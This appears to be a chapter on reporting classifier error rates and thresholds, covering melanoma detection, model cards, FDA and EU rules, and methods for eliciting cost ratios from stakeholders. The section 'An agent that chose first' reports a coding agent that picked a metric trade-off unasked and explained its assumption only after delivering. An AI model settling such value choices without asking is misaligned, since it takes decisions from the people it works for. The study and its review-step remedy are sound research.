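### What a melanoma detector's provider still has to decide

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find four choices that the accuracy duty leaves to the provider, using the example of a system that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles.

Plain accuracy is a poor metric for detecting melanoma because almost all moles are harmless. Weighting the errors means deciding how many needless examinations are as bad as one missed melanoma, and some people reject any such comparison.

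Their example of a misleading figure is an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. The news headline they cite claims only that it is 99.8% accurate "in ruling out cancer", which suggests that the figure is the share of people given the all-clear who did not have cancer. On either reading, the figure means little without the prevalence. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that clears everybody scores 99.8%. But suppose doctors use it on 10,000 patients they already suspect of having melanoma, 500 of whom do. If it clears 5,000 people and is right about 99.8% of them, it has missed only 10 melanomas and caught 490, which would be very good.

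A provider can combine recall (the true positive rate) and precision in an F-score, with an adjustable parameter, β, that gives recall more weight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that an outsider would struggle to work out what value judgments such a score contains. The reasoning used earlier for F1 shows why. The best threshold for calibrated scores is the best achievable F-score, F, divided by 1 + β², which implies that a missed case is (1 + β²)/F − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. With β = 2, that is 5.25 times for a model with a best score of 0.8 and 11.5 times for one with a best score of 0.4. A regulator who reads "we used β = 2" in the technical file therefore still doesn't know how the provider weighed a missed melanoma. Reporting recall and precision separately is clearer, but then the provider has to set a minimum for each.

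Melanoma looks different in different populations, so the result depends on whose moles are in the test set. A provider can match the overall shares of women and of Black patients in the test set and still include hardly any Black women. Photographs from different cameras may also vary in difficulty. If one patient contributes several photographs, the provider should put them all in either the training set or the test set, or the test won't measure how well the system performs on new patients. Keeping them together can make it harder to balance the other characteristics.

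To decide what performance is good enough, the provider might compare the system with a dermatologist, but would have to choose between an average one and the best. The standard also depends on the system's role. A system that replaces yearly specialist check-ups for high-risk patients should be better than the specialists, but a weaker one might still be useful to family doctors who see the general population.

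Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that a uniform performance threshold could not work across so many uses, and ask providers to document their reasons instead. They are right about the threshold, but the law could still prescribe what providers must report without setting a required level of performance. Error counts at a stated decision threshold are meaningful for a melanoma detector, an exam proctoring system and a benefit-fraud model alike.

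### Model cards and reporting guidelines

Voluntary documents are often more specific than the Act. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the best-known format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a document, usually one or two pages long, that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended use, test data and results. The format includes the decision threshold and the reason for choosing it, and breaks results down by group, including combinations such as older women. Ideally, an online card would let readers move a slider to see how the results change with the threshold.

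"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card reports results at a threshold of 0.5 only because the different error rates all fall in a similar range there. That reason may be enough for a smile detector, but a card for a melanoma detector should justify its threshold by the harm each type of error does.

Medical researchers have checklists for their papers. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, covers prediction models. Researchers should report performance for key subgroups with confidence intervals and, if the model sorts patients into classes, explain how they chose the thresholds. STARD-AI, which Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, covers diagnostic tests. It keeps the older STARD requirements to justify the cut-off and to print a table of test results against true diagnoses, from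 which readers can calculate the false positive and false negative rates. It also adds items on bias and fairness. Journals can enforce these checklists only for research papers, so a company that never publishes one can ignore them.

### American rules for medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as a device. Companies submit test results to the agency, which publishes a summary for most authorised devices. No general rule requires the summary to include the threshold, its rationale or subgroup results. Rules for some kinds of imaging software do require the labelling to summarise performance tests, with analyses by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting subgroup results and suggests a model card as one way to present them, but FDA guidance is not binding.

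Software that advises clinicians can be exempt from device regulation if it lets them review the basis for its recommendations and meets other conditions. The FDA began interpreting this exemption more broadly in January 2026. Seeing why a program recommends a drug is useful, but a doctor can't tell from that how often the program is wrong.

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools in certified health records software. From January 2025 it required developers such as Epic to show hospitals 31 facts about each tool they supply. These include measures of validity and fairness in test data, but not the threshold. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

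| Document | Threshold | Reason for the threshold | Both error rates | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU instructions for use | Not named | Not named | Not named | When appropriate |
| EU technical documentation | Not named | Only the choice of metrics needs a reason | Not named | Yes |
| Model card | Yes | Yes | Recommended | Yes, including combined groups |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, if the model classifies | Yes | Not named | Yes, for key groups |
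| STARD-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered by items on bias and fairness |
| FDA public summary | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule | Recommended in draft guidance |
| HTI-1 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Fairness measures |

None of these documents requires a cost ratio, though a calibrated threshold with an honest reason comes close to one.

### What developers publish

Studies of American medical devices suggest that companies disclose little unless they have to. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues read the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between January 2015 and December 2020. Only 17 summaries (13%) reported considering performance in demographic subgroups, and 59 didn't give the number of patients in the test.

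*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested, and fewer than one in five gave their ages. At most 3.6% could therefore have included error rates by ethnicity. Both studies cover only what was public, and the FDA may have seen more. They also predate the 2025 draft guidance.

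Model cards often lack evaluation results. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most had some information on training, but only about 15% had a filled-in evaluation section. The model card format includes thresholds and subgroup results, but that is of little use if developers leave the section blank.

For the EU's duties there is nothing to measure before December 2027.

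### Paperwork that nobody reads

A sceptic could take these figures as proof that disclosure rules produce paperwork but don't inform readers, because companies leave out what matters and busy readers ignore the rest. Even careful readers may draw the wrong conclusion, like the physicians who couldn't work out precision from a prevalence and two error rates. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues share some of this worry and warn that compliance with the accuracy duty could become superficial.

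The low figures come mostly from settings where nobody required the missing information, so they are better evidence against voluntary disclosure than against disclosure rules. The point about readers is stronger. It is a good reason to publish counts that need no calculation, such as "of 650 people flagged, 160 had the condition", and also a reason not to expect much from patients or caseworkers reading technical files.

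A disclosure can be useful even when very few people read it. One reader, Barenstein, found the mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS data, and could do so only because ProPublica had released the data along with its conclusions.

### Data that can't support the claim

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies collect some data to satisfy a regulator, and that other people then use it to rank systems, though it may not be fit for ranking.

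California required companies testing driverless cars to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time the automated system stopped driving during a test. Suppose one company has 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and another has 30 in 100,000 miles in a city centre. The second company's system could easily drive better. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as a comparison between them.

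Federal crash reports also omit the miles driven, so a company that drives ten times as far will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer per mile. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash.

A study of 7.14 million miles by Waymo cars with no human driver did better by comparing their crash rates per mile with those of human drivers. But the result depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. The study also needed Waymo's own mileage data and involvement, so independent researchers would have trouble repeating it. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles.

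Lin and colleagues sort these problems into four kinds of mismatch: the recorded event may not measure the ability in question, the number of opportunities for error may be unknown, conditions may differ, and companies may record events differently. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparison first specify the ability, outcome, exposure, conditions, data source and comparison group.

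The paper contains no new measurements, and its detailed evidence is all from driving, but its argument also applies to classifiers. A hospital will probably hear about a melanoma that the system missed, because the patient comes back with it, but few people would report an unnecessary referral. An incident log would therefore make false alarms look much rarer than they are. It would still be useful for spotting a sudden rise in missed cancers, which is what such logs are for.

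Annex IV requires figures from a planned test, which are less exposed to this problem than incident reports are. They can still mislead a buyer who compares two products tested on different patients. For example, detecting 95% of advanced melanomas in clear photographs may be a worse result than detecting 85% of early ones. Providers should therefore describe the test population alongside the error rates, and a buyer choosing between products needs both tested on the same cases.

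### Disclosure as a condition of challenge and audit

People who want to contest a decision need to know how often the system is wrong about people like them. A student flagged by an AI-writing detector can argue much more effectively with the detector's false positive rate and an estimate of how many essays are AI-written than by only saying they are innocent. The AI Act as adopted gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but this right doesn't expressly cover error rates.

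Auditors also need to know the threshold, because a bias test run at the wrong setting could have missed the bias in the police face-search software. Regulators cannot ask about a problem until someone tells them about it, and Britain's data regulator learned of that software's bias more than a year after ministers did.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A bank that publishes the exact threshold of its fraud detector helps fraudsters stay just below it. The bank could give the threshold to an auditor in confidence and publish only the error counts, which are much harder to exploit.

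The extra work would be modest for most developers. Anyone who has tested a classifier against known outcomes already has the four counts in its confusion matrix and the threshold that produced them. The reason for the threshold, the same counts for each group large enough to measure, and a description of the test population would add about a page. A clinic could then calculate precision at its own prevalence, and net benefit using its own weighting of false positives against false negatives, if the error rates hold for its patients.

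## Asking decision-makers and affected people to choose

To choose between settings A and B, a clinic needs a cost ratio as well as the error counts. The ratio is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, so it has to come from people rather than from more data about the model.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Another is to ask for a threshold, such as the risk of cancer at which someone would want a biopsy. By the 1/(1 + r) rule, a 10% threshold implies that one missed cancer is as bad as 9 false alarms. Asking both questions helps check whether the answers are consistent. If a doctor names a 10% threshold but says a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, the two ratios differ by a factor of more than five, and the doctor should see both before settling on one.

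Most people find it hard to say how many times worse one error is than another. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with ten people who had just compared the results of cancer classifiers. All ten knew which error they thought was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The participants found it easier to compare two sets of results than to put a number on how bad each error was.

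### Choosing between error tables

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposed metric elicitation, which infers the cost ratio from comparisons of this kind. Each choice shows whether a person's cost ratio is above or below the break-even ratio, which is the number of extra false alarms per extra case found. It is above if they pick the option that finds more cases.

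Suppose a clinic director can run the screening model at four settings. Setting A finds 160 of the 200 cases, with 490 false alarms. B finds 100 cases with 98 false alarms, C finds 180 with 1,090, and D finds 170 with 640.

| Question | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | Break-even ratio | Director's choice | Ratio must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or A? | 60 | 392 | 6.5 | A | above 6.5 |
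| A or C? | 20 | 600 | 30 | A | 6.5 to 30 |
| A or D? | 10 | 150 | 15 | D | 15 to 30 |

Three answers put the ratio between 15 and 30, which means a threshold between about 3% and 6% if the scores are calibrated. D has the lowest weighted error total at every ratio in that range, so the clinic can stop asking. A fourth question, "D or C?", would test whether the answers are consistent. C finds ten more cases than D but raises 450 more false alarms, so a director who answers consistently will pick D. A director who picks C has preferred D to A, A to C and C to D, and no single ratio can explain all three choices.

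Hiranandani and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. For someone with a fixed cost ratio, a calibrated model has one best threshold, and results get steadily worse as the threshold moves away from it in either direction. In each round, the software can therefore take five evenly spaced thresholds, ask the person to compare each with its neighbour, find where the preference reverses, and discard half of the range. It offers only tables that some classifier could produce, since a choice between a real classifier and a perfect one would reveal nothing about the ratio. They also extended the method to metrics such as F1 and proved that it tolerates some noise in the answers.

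Ali and colleagues were the first to try the algorithm on people, as far as they knew. Their ten subjects compared breast cancer classifiers whose results were shown per 100 patients. The table gives the ratios implied by the published weights. The last column is calculated from the rule that stopped the search after 20 comparisons.

| Inferred cost ratio | Number of people | Range left by the search |
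|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 1.7–1.9 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.9–2.2 |
| 6.1 | 3 | 5.4–7.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 6.1–8.1 |
| 31 | 2 | 20–63 |

The search divides the range of thresholds into equal steps, so it is least precise at high ratios, which matter most in cancer screening. Raising the threshold from 2% to 4%, for example, lowers the implied ratio from 49 to 24.

Each person then made 15 more choices between random pairs. The inferred ratio predicted at least 87% of these choices for nine people and 73% for the tenth. This is encouraging, but some of the random pairs may have been easy to predict. The researchers did not compare the ratio with a simpler method, such as assuming that people always prefer fewer missed cancers, which might also have done well.

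The subjects said that a description of each error's consequences would have helped. Some of the spread from 1.8 to 31 may therefore come from different ideas of what a false alarm involves. Someone who imagines a second scan should accept many more false alarms than someone who imagines surgery.

### Whether people understand what they see

A person's choice between two tables reveals little about their values if they misread the tables. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, showed members of the public a standard confusion matrix of results from COMPAS, which scores people's risk of reoffending. In a survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive". More than half were unsure in which direction to read the table, and 45% confused totals with their parts, for example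 by counting everyone flagged when asked only about those flagged correctly.

The researchers then tested five displays on 483 people who had never heard of a confusion matrix: the standard matrix, the same matrix with labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended", a tree diagram, a flow chart and a bar chart. Each person saw one display and answered 11 questions about two groups of defendants. The easiest asked for a count, and the hardest asked how likely the system was to label a new defendant high risk if that person would not reoffend. Plain labels significantly improved understanding, and the flow chart was the most helpful of the charts. Ali and colleagues later showed their subjects a flow chart and a bar chart together, and noticed that after a few rounds people tended to look only at the flow chart.

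*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) tests whether people understand the trade-off itself, such as what happens to missed cases when false alarms fall. The researchers built an interface with one slider for the threshold and another for the balance between total errors and equality between groups. They randomly assigned online workers to a version with a diagram, a version with text, or no interface, and analysed 286 people's answers.

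| | No interface | Diagram | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about basic concepts and trade-offs answered correctly | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Questions about trade-offs answered correctly | 36.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% |

Both interfaces were clearly better than nothing for understanding trade-offs, but the difference between the two was not significant. Even with the text version, people got about a third of the trade-off questions wrong, though there were only two. The three groups gave their own understanding similarly high ratings. Asking people whether they have understood is therefore a poor check, and a consultation should include a few questions with right answers.

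Despite the title, no designers took part. The researchers also interviewed six people with experience of criminal justice, who answered the questions without difficulty. One said that the interface could make a trade-off clear but couldn't help with the moral question of where to draw the line.

### What people choose

With the sliders in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, 29.4% of participants picked the middle threshold, which minimised the total number of errors. That choice implies a cost ratio of 1, meaning that wrongly detaining someone is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Some participants may have believed this, but others may have stopped in the middle because they were undecided.

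Opinions about equality between groups were more polarised, with 21.8% choosing the smallest possible gap and 16.8% choosing the fewest errors. In the researchers' example of Black and white defendants, reducing the gap from 158 people to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three extra errors for each one-person reduction in the gap.

Sliders show what people choose but not why. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) combined an interface for exploring a model's predictions with an interview about what the person thought while using it. The paper concluded that this let people express their views on fairness comprehensively. According to a summary in *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), participants in the child-maltreatment study chose among three measures of fairness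 between groups and kept the same preference whichever protected characteristic they were considering.

Luo and colleagues found much less consistency when they offered more options. They asked people with no AI training to assess a model that rated loan applicants, and analysed the choices of 26. Each person chose which characteristics mattered, picked or invented a fairness measure for each, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different characteristics. For age, the most common measure was whether the result stayed the same when only the applicant's age changed. For foreign workers, it was equal error rates. Nobody chose equal approval rates, a measure AI experts often use.

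Participants also set strict limits, averaging 6% for the age measure and 3.2% for foreign workers' error rates, while experts commonly allow 10% or 20%. But participants weren't asked what they would give up for a stricter limit, so their answers are closer to wishes than to trade-offs. Limits this strict would also be hard to check on the 200 applicants in the test data, because chance alone often produces gaps of six or seven percentage points between two groups of 100.

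A larger study, *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each participant considered one scenario in which software assesses people for a high-stakes decision. The trade-offs were between broader goals, rather than between false positives and false negatives. The table shows the share who put fairness first.

| Scenario | Fairness over accuracy | Fairness over privacy | Fairness over protection from tampering |
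|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | 20% | 73% | 40% |
| Mortgages | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Medical insurance | 22% | 44% | 45% |
| Hiring | 32% | 67% | 51% |

Privacy here meant preventing an employee from estimating how many women were in the training data. Most people put fairness ahead of privacy in sentencing and hiring, but not in mortgages or insurance. An organisation therefore can't safely assume that the public's priorities for one use apply to another.

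### Problems with the answers

The low support for fairness over accuracy may depend heavily on the wording. The hiring version described an unfair system as one that "strongly favors brunettes". Few people think of discrimination by hair colour as serious, and the answers might have been very different for race. Bosri and colleagues chose the mild word "favors" so that people would not feel pressed to give a socially acceptable answer, and they acknowledge that other wording could change the results. They also removed the neutral option after a pilot, so people with no preference had to pick a side or skip the question. Many participants regarded unfair results as inaccurate, which makes it harder to interpret a preference for accuracy as a rejection of fairness.

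The same error counts can also look different depending on the denominator, as with the live police cameras. A careful consultation would show the counts with more than one denominator and vary the order of the options between participants to see whether their answers change.

People who understand the question the same way will still disagree, and the method of combining their answers can decide the result. Suppose the ten people in the study by Ali and colleagues had to choose between settings A and B of the screening model, using the ratios inferred from their answers about breast cancer. Five have a ratio above the break-even of 6.5 and would choose A, and the other five would choose B. Averaging all ten ratios gives 10.5, which favours A, but averaging their thresholds gives 15.5%, equivalent to a ratio of about 5.5, which favours B. The organisers should therefore choose the method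 before anyone sees the answers. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* suggests either a voting method or a discussion in which people negotiate. A discussion at least gives them a chance to find out whether they disagree about values or about what happens after a flag.

Differences between social groups are harder to establish. In the prison scenario, Bosri and colleagues found that members of minorities were less accepting of automated decisions than other participants. The result was barely statistically significant and was one of about two dozen such comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

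The participants in these studies are also a poor sample of the people the systems affect. The ten who compared cancer classifiers were all between 25 and 28 years old. Of the 30 people Luo and colleagues recruited, 19 were in their twenties or just turning thirty and one was over 50. For a rare condition, even a random sample would include too few patients. At a prevalence of 2%, a panel of 50 people would on average include one person with the condition, so the organisers would have to recruit patients deliberately. They would also need to recruit people who have had a false alarm, few of whom belong to any organisation that could nominate them.

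Finally, a consultation may change nothing. If the clinic must fill all 198 appointments, it will flag the same number of people even if a panel settles on a ratio of 20. A college that can't adjust its vendor's model is in a similar position. Before asking, an organisation should state which settings are available and which answers would lead it to choose each one. If every answer would lead to the same setting, it should ask about the budget or the contract instead.

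### An agent that chose first

Software can also choose between metrics before anyone asks people which matters more. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a plan for selecting the best configuration of a classifier. The plan called for both accuracy and recall (the true positive rate) but did not rank them.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Recall |
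|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The agent picked 0.7 because it was more accurate, delivered that configuration, and explained its assumption only afterwards. The figures would fit a test of ten cases, three of them positive. If so, the higher threshold would remove three false alarms but miss two more cases, which is an improvement only to someone who thinks a missed case is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

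In a second run, the researchers added a review step that made the agent check the plan for unsettled choices before acting. This time the agent asked the user which metric had priority and offered a trade-off rule as an option. The user chose accuracy, as the agent had, but now the user made the decision, before the agent selected a configuration. With one run of each kind, the example can't show how often asking would change the result.

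Asking users about every decision would be a nuisance, but a monitor that chooses when to alert them will miss some decisions worth raising and send some needless alerts. Sun and colleagues tested this on 50 real coding sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. With the new review method, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without, while GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. If one session in ten contained such a decision, Luna would raise about 15 more needless alerts than GLM-5.3 for each additional useful one. That might be acceptable before a hospital changes an alert threshold, but it would be exhausting in routine programming.

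A narrower rule is to ask only when a cost is missing. In one test scenario from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a language model must decide whether to intervene to stop a student dropping out. The model is given the cost of missing a student who will drop out but not the cost of an unnecessary intervention. The correct response is to report the probability of dropout, name the missing cost and make no decision.

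### Who should decide

De Unánue and Sobrino, who draw on fifteen years of machine-learning work in government, argue that choosing fairness criteria and thresholds is a political decision that belongs to "stakeholders, not technicians". This is a good argument against leaving the choice to a data scientist, but stakeholders include groups with opposing interests.

The case for letting elected bodies set thresholds is that voters can remove them and that they answer both to victims of crime and to people whom the police wrongly suspect. But a legislature can't set the threshold for every hospital, and a score written into law could mean something different after the vendor updates the model. The legislature could more sensibly set a cost ratio or a maximum error rate. An elected majority may also care too little about errors that fall mainly on a minority.

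Professionals know better than most legislators what a missed cancer or an unnecessary operation involves. That knowledge narrows the range of sensible answers, but professionals still disagree. Clinicians have suggested ADNEX thresholds from 5% to 40%. Operators know how many flags their staff can handle, and they have to manage the resulting workload. But an operator may hear every day about missed cases and never meet the people harmed by false alarms, or the reverse.

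People affected by a system have the strongest claim to set its threshold when both kinds of error would harm the same person. A woman considering tamoxifen can choose her own risk threshold, and nobody else bears the consequences. In police searches, the two errors harm different people, and neither group should be able to set the threshold for the other. The most defensible arrangement for searches is for a body answerable to both groups to hear from them and then set the ratio of the two errors in public. Operators would supply the error counts for each available setting.

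The people choosing should also know what the organisation does now. De Unánue and Sobrino observe that many organisations resist describing their current practice because it is often embarrassing once visible. But existing decisions imply a cost ratio, and people may find it easier to judge whether that ratio is too high or too low than to invent one.

### Survey answers and real decisions

None of these studies measured whether showing people a trade-off changed the threshold of a system in use. Participants in *Keeping Designers in the Loop* chose a model that no court was going to use, and Bosri and colleagues note that hypothetical scenarios may lack the emotional weight of real cases. The agent's user did determine a configuration, but only in a controlled test.

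The British police threshold is a real example. Chiefs raised it after learning about the bias and lowered it again after forces complained about losing leads. Information about errors can evidently lead officials to change a deployed threshold in either direction. But a single case can't separate the effect of seeing the trade-off from that of pressure by people who disliked the result.

Hospitals already choose their own alert thresholds for Epic's sepsis model, so researchers could test whether seeing error counts changes that choice. They could give half the hospitals in a study the error counts at several thresholds and the other half only the AUC, then compare the thresholds in use six months later.
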